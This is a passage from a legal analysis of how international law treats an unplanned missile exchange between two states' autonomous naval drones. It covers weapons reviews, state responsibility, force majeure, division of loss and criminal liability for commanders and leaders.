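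The second reply is less convincing when the response is also automatic. If State B knew that its missiles would cause State A's coastal guns to fire across a ferry route, the danger to the ferry would resemble other indirect harm, and a commander could reasonably include it. But nothing in the ICRC's reading suggests that an attacker must estimate the possible casualties of a general war.

The ICRC accepts that an attacker may sometimes assess the military advantage of several strikes together. For example, a force might send loitering munitions like the Harpy against radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. Even then, the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. The rule excludes the advantage or disadvantage of being at war.

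The rules on precautions come closest to a duty to slow down. Besides checking their targets, attackers must do everything feasible to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also give advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The ICRC says that if an autonomous weapon strikes too quickly for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to use a slower one where that is feasible and would spare civilians. This could have required State B to keep an officer in control in a busy shipping lane, but it did not require that in empty water with only drones present.

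Deeks's tampering scenario shows how much the presence of civilians affects the legal analysis. State B corrupts the data State A uses to train its drones, and the drones mistake a third state's cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship and fire on it. Deeks concludes that State B arguably violated humanitarian law by enabling an indiscriminate use of force. State A's legal position depends on how reasonably it tested and secured its system. Deeks also examines whether the third state may strike back, which is governed by the law on resorting to force.

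### Predictability and limits on use

In the March 2026 version of its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC interprets existing law as imposing strict limits on them. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and strikes a target, but says that all these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. On this view, a commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its use, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

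Commanders cannot comply with humanitarian law if they cannot tell what a weapon will do. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful, if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because they would be firing without knowing what they would hit. It has particular doubts about weapons that continue to learn after activation. It also doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of complex swarms, whose members can behave together in ways that nobody programmed.

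The paper lists "unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems", including the enemy's, among the dangers to civilians, and conflict escalation among its wider concerns. It also says that users must understand how a weapon reacts to deception, countermeasures and other defensive action by the enemy. State A therefore needed to know what its drones would do if an opponent jammed them, and it did know, because it had trained them to fire warning shots.

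The drones could therefore pass a demanding test of predictability, because each navy could predict how its own drones would behave, even though neither could predict the combined result. Together, the two fleets resembled a swarm with unprogrammed behaviour, but no commander had activated both, so nobody had a duty to assess how they would behave together. The drones would be more likely to fail the ICRC's test if civilians were nearby, because a commander who could not tell how an exchange would develop could not be confident of sparing them.

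Limits on use may do more to prevent escalation than predictability does. The ICRC reads the existing rules as limiting an autonomous weapon's targets, operating area, running time and number of strikes, and as requiring human supervision and a way to switch it off. It wants a treaty to spell this out, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require. These limits are meant to protect civilians, but a weapon that operates for a day in a small area will also meet fewer foreign weapons than one that roams for months or, like the drones in Deeks's malfunction scenario, is supposed to stay at sea indefinitely.

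In 1907, states set a precedent by agreeing on rules for automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a vessel touches them. Some of the rules required mines to become harmless if their users lost control of them. States wanted to protect peaceful shipping, not to keep rival navies from fighting by accident. Still, if State B's drones had disarmed their missiles whenever they lost contact with a human supervisor, they might never have fired. But this would have left the drones defenceless for much of a patrol, which many navies would refuse to accept.

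### Weapons reviews and encounters with other systems

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to check whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Some major powers, including the United States, have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC considers reviews important for every state. A reviewer examines the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to consider every possible misuse.

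Whether a review must cover encounters with other automated systems depends partly on what a navy expects. A reviewer could reasonably ignore such encounters if few navies had underwater drones. But if Deeks is right that escalation between these drones is now foreseeable, they are part of expected use, and a review that assumes the sea contains only crewed ships is incomplete.

A review that included such encounters would not necessarily find the weapon unlawful. Under humanitarian law, the reviewer would ask whether an encounter could cause the drones to strike civilians or make their effects uncontrollable. For State B's drones in remote waters, the answer might be no. The reviewer could then approve them even though the review had shown that they would sink any vessel that fired a warning shot.

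Article 36 may reach further than this, because it also requires review against any other rule of international law that binds the state. Read literally, that includes the Charter's ban on force. The usual reply is that the Charter governs a government's decision to use force and does not regulate weapon design. This is persuasive for an ordinary torpedo, which somebody must decide to launch, but less so for a drone with standing instructions to open fire, because the drone's design contains part of that decision. A reviewer could ask whether those instructions would make the drone use force when there was no armed attack. There are good reasons to ask, but we cannot go so far as to say that states already accept a duty to do so.

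Reviews can also become outdated. The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes how it works, including a change that comes from machine learning. But when weapons interact, the danger can increase because the other side has changed its weapon. If State B's drones had originally fled from gunfire and a software update had made them shoot back, State A's review would have become outdated without any change to State A's drones. State A might not learn of the update. Regular reviews based on new intelligence would help, but Article 36 does not clearly require them.

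There is also no agreed minimum score for recognising lawful targets. Deeks cites a report by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which notes that a weapon might recognise them 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time in a test and leaves the acceptable figure to be decided case by case. Deeks also cites a former ICRC adviser who argues for a very high level of confidence, because the commander has to judge an autonomous weapon's attacks earlier than those of other weapons. These percentages measure only how well a drone recognises targets. If anything that shoots at State B's drones counts as a target, the drones could score 100 per cent and still sink State A's fleet.

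### Whether this is a gap in humanitarian law

States rely on the Charter, not humanitarian law, to prevent wars, so humanitarian law does not have a gap just because two states can comply with it and still go to war by accident. Adding the risk of war to the proportionality rule could even weaken the protection of civilians, because soldiers would have to decide who was to blame for the escalation before they knew what they could lawfully attack.

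A second reply is that the central challenge is a failure to comply with the law in good faith, not a lack of rules. EJIL:Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* describes this as the ICRC's long-held position on the Geneva Conventions. It may be true of most harm to civilians in war, but it does not fit the drones case, where both states could have followed the targeting rules in good faith. The ICRC itself says that existing humanitarian law does not provide all the answers on autonomous weapons.

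The first reply is right about distinction, proportionality and precautions, but two difficulties remain. One is that the mistake exception makes it unclear whether humanitarian law applies after an exchange that no government wanted. States could settle this without changing the aims of the law, for example by agreeing that the protective rules apply from the first shot, whatever its cause.

The other concerns how states use the law. For many weapons, compliance with humanitarian law is a reasonable test of whether a navy may deploy them, because a person will later decide whether to start shooting. With State B's drones, nobody makes that later decision. A legal adviser who certifies that the drones can distinguish warships from ferries has answered an important question, but somebody still has to check what the drones will do when another state's drones fire a warning shot.

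## The responsibility of states for unplanned exchanges

Even if the missile launch in the drones case broke the UN Charter, a court would still have to decide whether it was State B's act and what State B owes. The rules for this are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. They begin with the principle that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts. Under Article 2, such an act has two elements, neither of which refers to intent: conduct attributable to the state and a breach of one of its international obligations.

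### Attribution

A state can act only through people, so the law needs rules on whose conduct counts as the state's own. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, counts. Under Article 7, it counts even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as the organ is acting in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible, even if the soldiers had disobeyed orders, because they wore uniform and used army premises.

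Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), applies these rules to software that conducts cyber operations without real-time human control. One of his examples is Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by a US defence research agency. It defended its own server and attacked those of its rivals, and its choices often surprised its developers. Haataja thinks such surprises make no difference to attribution, because a court would ask only whether the official who used the software was acting with apparent state authority. Under this mainstream view, a state is answerable for the weapons its forces field. It would usually remain so if it hired a contractor to run them, because Articles 5 and 8 cover private bodies that exercise governmental authority by law or act on a state's instructions.

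State B's navy deployed the drones, so their actions seem easy to attribute to the state. Leys warns that a government might still deny responsibility by claiming that the drones had exceeded the authority the navy gave them, that the manufacturer was to blame or that hackers had taken control. Such a denial could help both sides, because leaders who do not want a war may find it easier to hold back if they can blame a technical fault. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk in 2019, President Trump suggested that the shot was a mistake by someone "loose and stupid".

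Most of these denials would fail under Article 7, and Leys does not say that they would be legally correct. He worries that a state that disowns its machines to avoid a war could also disown them after they kill civilians in one. A government can avoid that risk by accepting that the launch was its own act, saying that nobody wanted it and offering compensation, much as the United States did after Flight 655 without admitting liability.

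*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* proposes a different and more direct form of attribution, which would treat future machines that can rewrite their own rules of operation like state organs. The article notes that no general rule makes states responsible for their objects, although special regimes exist for some, such as spacecraft. Under the mainstream view, the state is responsible because a commander wrongly decided to use the weapon. The article considers this unfair to the commander if a properly reviewed weapon malfunctions in conditions like those of its tests. It bases its proposal on a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice that defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". The Court had human beings in mind, and the article accepts that nobody has used the idea in practice.

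The drones case poses a small difficulty in identifying State B's act, because the officer who sent its drones to sea used no force that day and no human was acting when they fired. If the drones were an organ of State B, the firing itself would be the state's act, but the proposal does not cover them because they followed fixed instructions. The proposal is probably unnecessary here, because mines raise the same difficulty and states can already be held responsible for laying them. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held the United States responsible for mining ports, although passing ships set off the explosions.

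### Breach without fault

Lawyers used to disagree about whether a state could be responsible when none of its officials was at fault. The 2001 articles mostly settle this by making the answer depend on which rule the state broke. If that rule has no mental element, the commission's commentary says, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention".

The articles do not include a general requirement of intent because they have to work for every obligation a state can have. As the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains, they state the general conditions of responsibility and its legal consequences. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, whereas a state can break a tariff agreement through a clerical error. A general requirement of intent would have changed the terms of the tariff agreement and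 of thousands of other treaties.

Whether State B committed a breach therefore still depends on the disputes about Article 2(4) and mistaken self-defence, which the articles do not resolve. Humanitarian law likewise sets its own test of fault. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but did not find a violation, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) reports that states also disagree about accidents. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction does not in itself violate humanitarian law. Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous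 weapons, including through malfunctions and other "undesired or unexpected outcomes". The two governments' dispute may be about when an accident breaks a rule rather than about responsibility.

A breach does not require damage either, unless the rule itself does. State A's warning shots hit nothing, but if they were an unlawful threat of force, State A would be responsible for them. State B could claim little more than an acknowledgement or an apology.

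### Force majeure

Of the six circumstances that excuse a breach, the most relevant here is *force majeure*, which Article 23 defines in two paragraphs.

- **The conditions.** An irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, must have made it materially impossible to comply with the obligation.
- **The exclusions.** The excuse is not available if the state's own conduct caused the situation, "either alone or in combination with other factors", or if the state had assumed the risk.

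*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) gives examples of how narrow the excuse of force majeure is. In 1906, French officers at gunnery practice killed an American on a passing ship. France had to pay because the death, though unintended, resulted from neglect. By contrast, an arbitral tribunal rejected France's claim over a lighthouse that Greece requisitioned in 1915 and enemy action later destroyed. The commission also accepted that the excuse might apply if an aircraft in distress accidentally released its bombs, but only if the crew could not have avoided the distress.

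State B would struggle to meet the conditions. Deeks considers such a clash foreseeable now, and Albader adds that a state cannot claim the behaviour of a weapon was beyond its control when it chose to deploy that weapon. The hardest condition to meet is impossibility, because difficulty is not enough. State B could have complied by instructing its drones, for example, to withdraw when fired on.

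The exclusions also count against State B, because its instruction to return fire helped cause the sinking. The phrase "in combination with other factors" means that State A's part in the clash does not automatically allow State B to use the excuse. Albader accepts that a state that merely contributed in good faith may still be able to use it. But State B did more than that, because its instruction led directly to the missile launch.

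Albader relies most heavily on assumed risk. Every state knows that autonomous weapons can malfunction or be hacked, so in her view a state that deploys them accepts the consequences. She compares this to the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight.

This argument goes too far, because under the commission's commentary a state must assume a risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Sending a drone on patrol does not meet that standard. States accepted a risk in writing in the space treaty, but they have not done so for autonomous weapons. If deploying a weapon always counted as assuming the risk, the crew of the aircraft in distress could never have had an excuse. The stronger arguments against State B are that it could have foreseen the clash and that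 its own instruction caused the launch.

Writers disagree about whether a state is responsible for malfunctions. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* says that a simple mechanical malfunction, unlike a design failure, usually counts as *force majeure*, whereas Albader would hold the state responsible for both. The disagreement matters for Deeks's scenario, in which faulty drones sink two warships. State B cannot plead malfunction in the drones case, because its drones worked as designed.

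Under Article 26, a state can never excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on aggression is one such norm, but lawyers disagree about whether every minor use of force falls under it. Article 27 leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must still pay for the material loss it caused.

### Interference by another state

In Deeks's poisoned-data scenario, State B's tampering leads State A's drones to fire on a cruise ship flying the flag of neighbouring State C and on a naval operations centre in State C's territory. This changes the analysis because State B is partly to blame even though it fired no weapon. State B knew that its tampering might lead to missile launches, although it did not necessarily want them.

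State A's responsibility depends partly on when State B interfered. If State B corrupted the data before State A's weapons review, Deeks thinks State A is probably responsible, assuming that a reasonable state would have secured its data and run tests that revealed the problem. If State B instead hacked the drones after testing, and State A had reasonable defences, State A could argue that it had met the standard of care or that the hack was *force majeure*. Deeks expects lawyers to disagree about the *force majeure* argument. Albader would reject it, since hacking is a known risk and no autonomous system is completely secure.

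State A might also argue that State B coerced it. Under Article 18, a state that knowingly coerces another into a wrongful act is responsible for that act. But coercion normally means putting pressure on a government, and State A's government did not know about the tampering. Deeks thinks "hijacked" is a more accurate description of what State B did to the drones. If State B's hackers had been steering the drones, it would be natural to treat the strike as State B's own.

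Few lawyers would call corrupting data a use of force in itself. But if State B could foresee that the drones would launch missiles, there is a stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against State C. If State B could not foresee this, it probably broke only the rule against intervening in State A's affairs, and State C would have a weaker claim against it.

State A has no such defence in the drones case. State B jammed State A's sonar but did not alter State A's software, so the decision to answer jamming with warning shots was still State A's.

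### Dividing the loss

A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances require this, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation for sunk drones would normally be money. The promise could matter more, because both navies could send out identical drones the next day. State B might promise to change the instruction that made its drones fire.

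Article 47 covers cases in which several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, such as a joint operation. The injured state can claim against any of them, but it cannot recover more than it lost. The article does not fit the drones case, because State A and State B were not acting together. According to the commission's commentary, when states contribute to the same damage through separate wrongful acts, the responsibility of each depends on its own conduct and its own obligations.

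An injured state may not have to work out each wrongdoer's share. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine damage to two British warships because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it ordered Albania to pay the full compensation of £843,947, even though whoever laid them was also to blame. By the same reasoning, State C in the poisoned-data scenario could claim its whole loss from State A or, if the tampering breached an obligation owed to State C, from State B. It could not collect twice, and States A and B would have to divide the compensation between themselves.

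In the drones case, one of the two states that caused the loss also suffered it. Article 39, which reduces reparation when the injured state contributed to its own loss, therefore matters more than Article 47. The contribution must be a "wilful or negligent action or omission", but need not be unlawful.

Suppose the sunk drones were worth $100 million, and a tribunal found State B in breach but attributed 40 per cent of the loss to State A's carelessness. State B would owe $60 million. The tribunal would have to use its judgement to set the percentage, because the articles contain no formula.

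Now suppose that State A's drones had returned fire and sunk $30 million worth of State B's drones before they were destroyed. If the tribunal found both states in breach and kept the same shares, the claims would be:

- State A's claim: $100 million × 0.6 = $60 million
- State B's claim: $30 million × 0.4 = $12 million
- Net payment from State B to State A: $48 million

State A would end up bearing $52 million, or 40 per cent, of the $130 million total loss, and State B would bear the other $78 million. But if State A's return fire was lawful, State B would have no claim for its own drones and would bear $90 million, even though the two sides' shares of the blame had not changed.

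The result is so sensitive because the law requires a breach before it divides the loss. A state that was half the cause of the harm but broke no rule can receive less compensation for its own losses, but it never has to pay any to others. If one of State B's missiles had gone astray and sunk a freighter from State C, State C could probably claim only from State B, even though State A's warning shots had triggered the launch.

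### Lost and secret evidence

A tribunal could reach such figures only if it knew what had happened. State A's drones are on the seabed, along with any recordings they had not transmitted. State B's drones survived, so State B has the better evidence. State A would first have to prove who fired the missiles, because it had encountered State B's drones only as unknown craft. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States failed to prove that Iran was responsible for a missile attack on one ship and a mine that damaged another.

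Missing evidence can hurt State B too, because a state that claims self-defence must prove the facts behind its claim. Without a reliable record of the warning shots, State B could lose a defence it might otherwise have won.

Some evidence will exist but remain secret. Leys expects armed forces to hide how much authority they give their autonomous weapons, since an enemy could exploit the information. This secrecy should not prevent attribution, because Article 7 covers acts that exceed an organ's authority, but it would make carelessness much harder to prove. State B could hardly show that State A's instructions were negligent without seeing them, and State A might rather accept a smaller award than disclose them.

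Bo and colleagues point out that states do not have to publish their weapons reviews, even when a review finds a weapon unlawful. They also note that another state is unlikely to bring a claim over a missing review, because the omission by itself injures nobody. However, digital logs may make it easier to trace what an autonomous weapon did than to reconstruct a soldier's decision.

Reconstructing an interaction between two systems requires both sides' logs. State B's logs might record an incoming shot but not that State A's drones had aimed it to miss. State A's might record jamming but not whether State B's drones had classified the sonar as hostile. If the two sides' clocks differed by a few seconds, even the order of events could be uncertain.

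*Corfu Channel* gives mixed guidance on withheld evidence. The Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, where the proof would have been. But when Britain, citing naval secrecy, refused to produce some of its own orders, the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A navy that withholds its drones' logs might hope for the same treatment. Rules requiring weapons to record their encounters would therefore help only if states also had to share the recordings.

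### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" to avoid some of these arguments about fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. She was concerned that an autonomous weapon could cause what looks like an atrocity without anyone having the state of mind that a war crime requires. Under her 2016 proposal, the state that used the weapon would be strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law. In 2022 she proposed a broader scheme that would also make states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts in war.

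Leys suggests applying the idea when an autonomous weapon fires in mistaken self-defence. The state using the weapon would owe compensation without having to accept moral blame. He calls this a kind of "emergency release valve" because a government that receives compensation may find it easier to explain to its public why it is not retaliating.

One objection to such a scheme is that the states with the most autonomous weapons would have the most to lose from agreeing to it. A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of an attack. It could order a strike, blame the software and pay, and the victim might struggle to prove that the strike was deliberate. The victim would still have to show whose weapon caused the damage, and then collect the money. Albania did not settle its debt from *Corfu Channel* until the 1990s.

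Crootof's proposals would not help State A, because its loss involved no harm to civilians and, on Deeks's analysis, no violation of humanitarian law. Leys's version might cover the sinking as mistaken self-defence, but strict liability is awkward when both sides helped cause the harm. If State B had to pay for every drone it sank, State A would have little financial reason to stop its own drones from shooting at jammers. A tribunal could reduce the payment because of State A's carelessness, but State B would then have to prove fault, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

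The Space Liability Convention handles this problem better than a simple rule of strict liability. It imposes absolute liability for harm to people on the ground and aircraft in flight, because they have no part in causing a collision in orbit. A state whose satellite damages another state's satellite in space pays only if it was at fault. If the collision also injures a third state, that state can recover its full loss from either of the other two, which then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish their shares.

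Under a similar treaty for autonomous weapons, the owners of State C's freighter could quickly get compensation from either navy, even if both sets of logs were lost. State A's claim for its drones would still depend on fault. The treaty could not easily cover a wider war. If State A's government bombed one of State B's ports the next day, the deaths there would result from a decision that people made with time to think. Holding State B liable for those deaths because its drones had fired first would make it pay for a decision by State A's government.

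## Criminal liability without intent

Unlike a claim against State B, a criminal case needs a human defendant. For most international crimes, the court must also find that the defendant had a guilty mind (*mens rea*). In the drones case, the obvious suspect is the commander in State B's navy who switched the drones on. A prosecutor might also consider the commander's superiors, the engineers and the country's leaders.

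### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who is virtually certain that a missile will kill civilians meets this standard, but one who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance probably does not.

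Additional Protocol I, by contrast, makes attacking civilians a war crime if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary, which Bo and colleagues quote, interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness, in which a person is unsure of a result but accepts that it may happen. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, in which the person never thought about the result.

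Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction at the ICC. The Rome Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Others think it may cover *dolus eventualis*, a related civil law concept in which a person foresees that harm is likely and accepts it.

According to Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent only for launching the attack, and to have accepted recklessness about whether the targets were civilians. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, a text that guides its judges, requires intent on both points. On that reading, the ICC could not try a commander who fired without aiming at any particular military target and did not care who was hit. The main exception is a disproportionate attack,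 but the commander must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

The narrow reading fits the text of Article 30 better, since "will occur" does not naturally describe a risk. It also leaves much conduct unpunished. Neither treaty makes it a war crime merely to neglect precautions, the failure most likely to lead to an unplanned exchange.

### The commander who switched the drones on

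A court would need to find that the commander had done something criminal before considering the commander's state of mind. A few theorists argue that a machine's movements can be criminal acts of the machine itself. Gaeta disagrees, arguing that whoever uses an autonomous weapon for an attack performs that attack, even if the weapon fails and hits something the user never meant to hit, as with a faulty missile. The next question is what the user knew.

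Her reasoning assumes that the user set out to attack something, whereas State B's commander sent the drones on a peacetime patrol. Under the ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, the attack would have begun when the commander switched the drones on. But a war crime requires an armed conflict, and the Elements of Crimes require the accused to have been aware of the facts that established one. No conflict existed at that point, so the commander could not have been aware of such facts. If the attack instead began with the missile launch, a conflict may have existed by then, but no human was acting at that moment.

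Another, simpler obstacle is that naval drones are lawful targets in an armed conflict, so sinking them would not be a war crime even if the commander had wanted it. To test the mental element, suppose that one missile also hits a ferry and kills passengers, and that a court accepts that an armed conflict existed.

The verdict would then depend on what the commander knew about the drones. Bo and colleagues report that writers disagree about how much a user has to know. Some want users to understand the weapon's internal workings, while others think it is enough to know what effects a particular attack will have. Either way, users may rely on colleagues who tested the weapon in good faith. The weapon's legal review and manual also help establish what the user knew, because using a weapon outside the approved conditions can be evidence of intent or knowledge.

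State B's commander followed the manual and never imagined the encounter. That rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness. The commander may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for criminal liability under either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and others would treat the negligence as a disciplinary matter.

In the drones case, nobody had the chance to stop the attack. An officer who watched the launch on a screen and did nothing might be criminally liable, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, and it remains unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing the crime.

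The engineers are even harder to convict. Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, without any link to a particular conflict. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and State B's engineers had no such purpose.

Intent can be clear when someone deliberately tampers with a system. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) includes a scenario in which a cyber specialist corrupts an enemy's training data so that the enemy's weapons will strike civilian buildings. The specialist wants civilians to die, so intent is clear. In Deeks's poisoned-data scenario, State B knew only that its tampering might lead to missile launches, so whether its hackers committed a crime would depend partly on how the dispute about recklessness is resolved.

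### The time between authorisation and attack

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call the delay between a human decision and the harm "temporal displacement". A commander who authorises an autonomous cyber weapon that attacks later can deny having known what it would do. The denial is more believable if the commander had no contact with the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

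*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) suggests that the length of the delay before harm occurs matters less than what the person decided at the start. It compares a landmine with a group of AI agents that a civilian hacker launches against a military supply network. A mine may explode years later, but the only choice involved is the one somebody made when laying it. The agents make a series of their own choices over hours or days, and the hacker specified none of the choices that cause the harm. The paper is about whether such a hacker takes a direct part in hostilities, so it offers only an analogy for criminal guilt.

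On this comparison, State B's drones are closer to the mine, because their makers had fixed in advance what would trigger the missiles. The makers failed to foresee the encounter with State A's drones, and a shorter patrol would not have helped them foresee it. But the delay gives a commander time to learn more. If intelligence about State A's drones had arrived during the patrol, the commander would have found it much harder to claim ignorance.

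### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes them responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Because "should have known" covers negligence, this rule appeals to people who want to hold someone responsible for what a machine did.

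Command responsibility is difficult to apply here because somebody else must have committed a crime. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that this must be a human subordinate who met every element of the offence, including the mental one. A drone cannot have intent or be punished. She discusses the opposing view of Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who compare control over an autonomous weapon to control over soldiers because a commander can direct, restrict or withdraw it. She replies that commanders can do the same with every weapon they have, including a rifle, which nobody considers a subordinate. Her reply seems right, so the admiral committed no crime if the officer below, who launched State B's drones, committed none.

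Even if a subordinate has committed a crime, the superior must have had some notice of it to be liable. Malik and colleagues discuss the *Blaškić* case, in which the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted a similar rule in that court's statute. They held that a superior was liable only if information actually available to him put him on notice of his subordinates' offences. Knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. By that standard, an admiral would not be liable merely because he knew what a drone was capable of doing.

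Article 28 is broader, so the ICC could decide differently. But in a fast exchange, a commander may receive no information before the harm is done. If the drones take 40 seconds to go from jamming to missiles and the first message reaches shore an hour later, the admiral could not have learned anything in time to prevent the launch. The duty to punish would remain because it arises afterward, but it also requires that a subordinate committed a crime.

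### Aggression

Aggression is the crime closest to what went wrong in the drones case, because it concerns the resort to force itself and does not require civilian victims. States added a definition to the Rome Statute in 2010 as Article 8 *bis*, and the ICC has been able to try the crime since July 2018. The definition has three main parts.

- **Leadership.** The accused must be in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. This covers heads of government, defence ministers and perhaps the most senior officers.
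- **A manifest violation.** The state's act must plainly violate the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. When they adopted the definition, states agreed that no one of these three could be enough by itself.
- **Participation.** The accused must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act.

Article 8 *bis* lists an attack on another state's "marine and air fleets" as a possible act of aggression, so sinking State A's drones could qualify in principle. But it would be hard to call the violation manifest when nobody died and lawyers disagree about whether the sinking was an armed attack or even a use of force. If the drones had sunk two crewed warships, as in Deeks's malfunction scenario, the act would be much graver, but the fact that it was an accident would still count against a conviction.

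Leadership and participation are difficult to prove against the same person. The commander who launched the drones took part but probably does not lead the state. A defence minister who approved the drones' instructions helps to lead it, and a prosecutor might call the approval "planning" or "preparation". But the minister approved a rule for self-defence and did not plan to attack State A. The Elements of Crimes also require leaders to have been aware of the facts that made the use of force a manifest violation, and the minister did not know there would be any.

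Coco cites Christine Carpenter's work on adapting the crime of aggression to AI for the view that crimes committed through an AI system remain attributable to humans. That view covers a leader who uses drones to start a war, or who provokes a rival's drones to get an excuse for one, but it does not help where no leader chose to use force. If the minister learned of the sinking and ordered the drones to continue, a leader would have made that choice. Even then, unless the Security Council refers the case, the ICC cannot try nationals of states outside the Rome Statute, such as Americans, Russians and Chinese, for aggression.

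### If the commander had read a test report

In a variation of this case with one fact changed, State B's commander deployed the drones despite having read a test report that predicted the loop. In 30 of 100 simulated encounters with another navy's armed drones, the two sides escalated from sonar to missiles.

Suppose the commander expected ten such meetings during the patrol. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of ending in missile fire, the chance of missile fire in at least one was 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The commander could not have known which meeting would lead to it but could be almost certain that at least one would. Coco reports an argument that would help a prosecutor, that harm can occur "in the ordinary course of events" when someone deploys a system in conditions where it predictably fails.

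However, a war crime depends on harm to civilians or other protected targets. Suppose 1 exchange in 50 would hit a civilian vessel. The chance of that would then be 0.6 per cent in any one meeting and about 6 per cent over ten. A commander who knew of this risk and ignored it may have been reckless, which could be enough under Additional Protocol I. But knowing of the risk falls well short of knowing that civilians will die. The case would be stronger if the report had described a more direct danger to civilians. In another of Coco's scenarios, a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has previously mistaken civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school.

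| Possible liability | No report | Commander had read the report |
|---|---|---|
| War crime, only drones sunk | None | None |
| War crime, ferry also hit in an armed conflict | Very unlikely | Arguable if recklessness is enough; doubtful at the ICC |
| Superior's command responsibility for the ferry | None | Possible only if the commander committed a crime and the superior at least should have known |
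| Aggression | None | None for the commander, who is not a leader |
| Military discipline | Possible for carelessness | Much more likely |
| State B's responsibility | Depends on the rule and the standard of care | Very hard to call the clash unforeseen or the deployment reasonable |

The report therefore weakens State B's own defence most. A defence minister who had also read it could no longer claim not to have known that force was likely. An aggression charge would still fail unless the violation was manifest.

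A prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the commander had read the report and understood it. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, notes that writers who put a number on this standard usually choose 90 to 95 per cent certainty, whereas research has found that juries often convict when they perceive the probability of guilt as 50 to 75 per cent.

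### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

People could die on the ferry without anyone being guilty of a crime. Heller argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this is nothing new. If an unexpected wind carries bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby village, the bombardier is not a war criminal. Neither is a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes make errors for which nobody is criminally responsible. He thinks the right question is whether they will do so more often than soldiers do.

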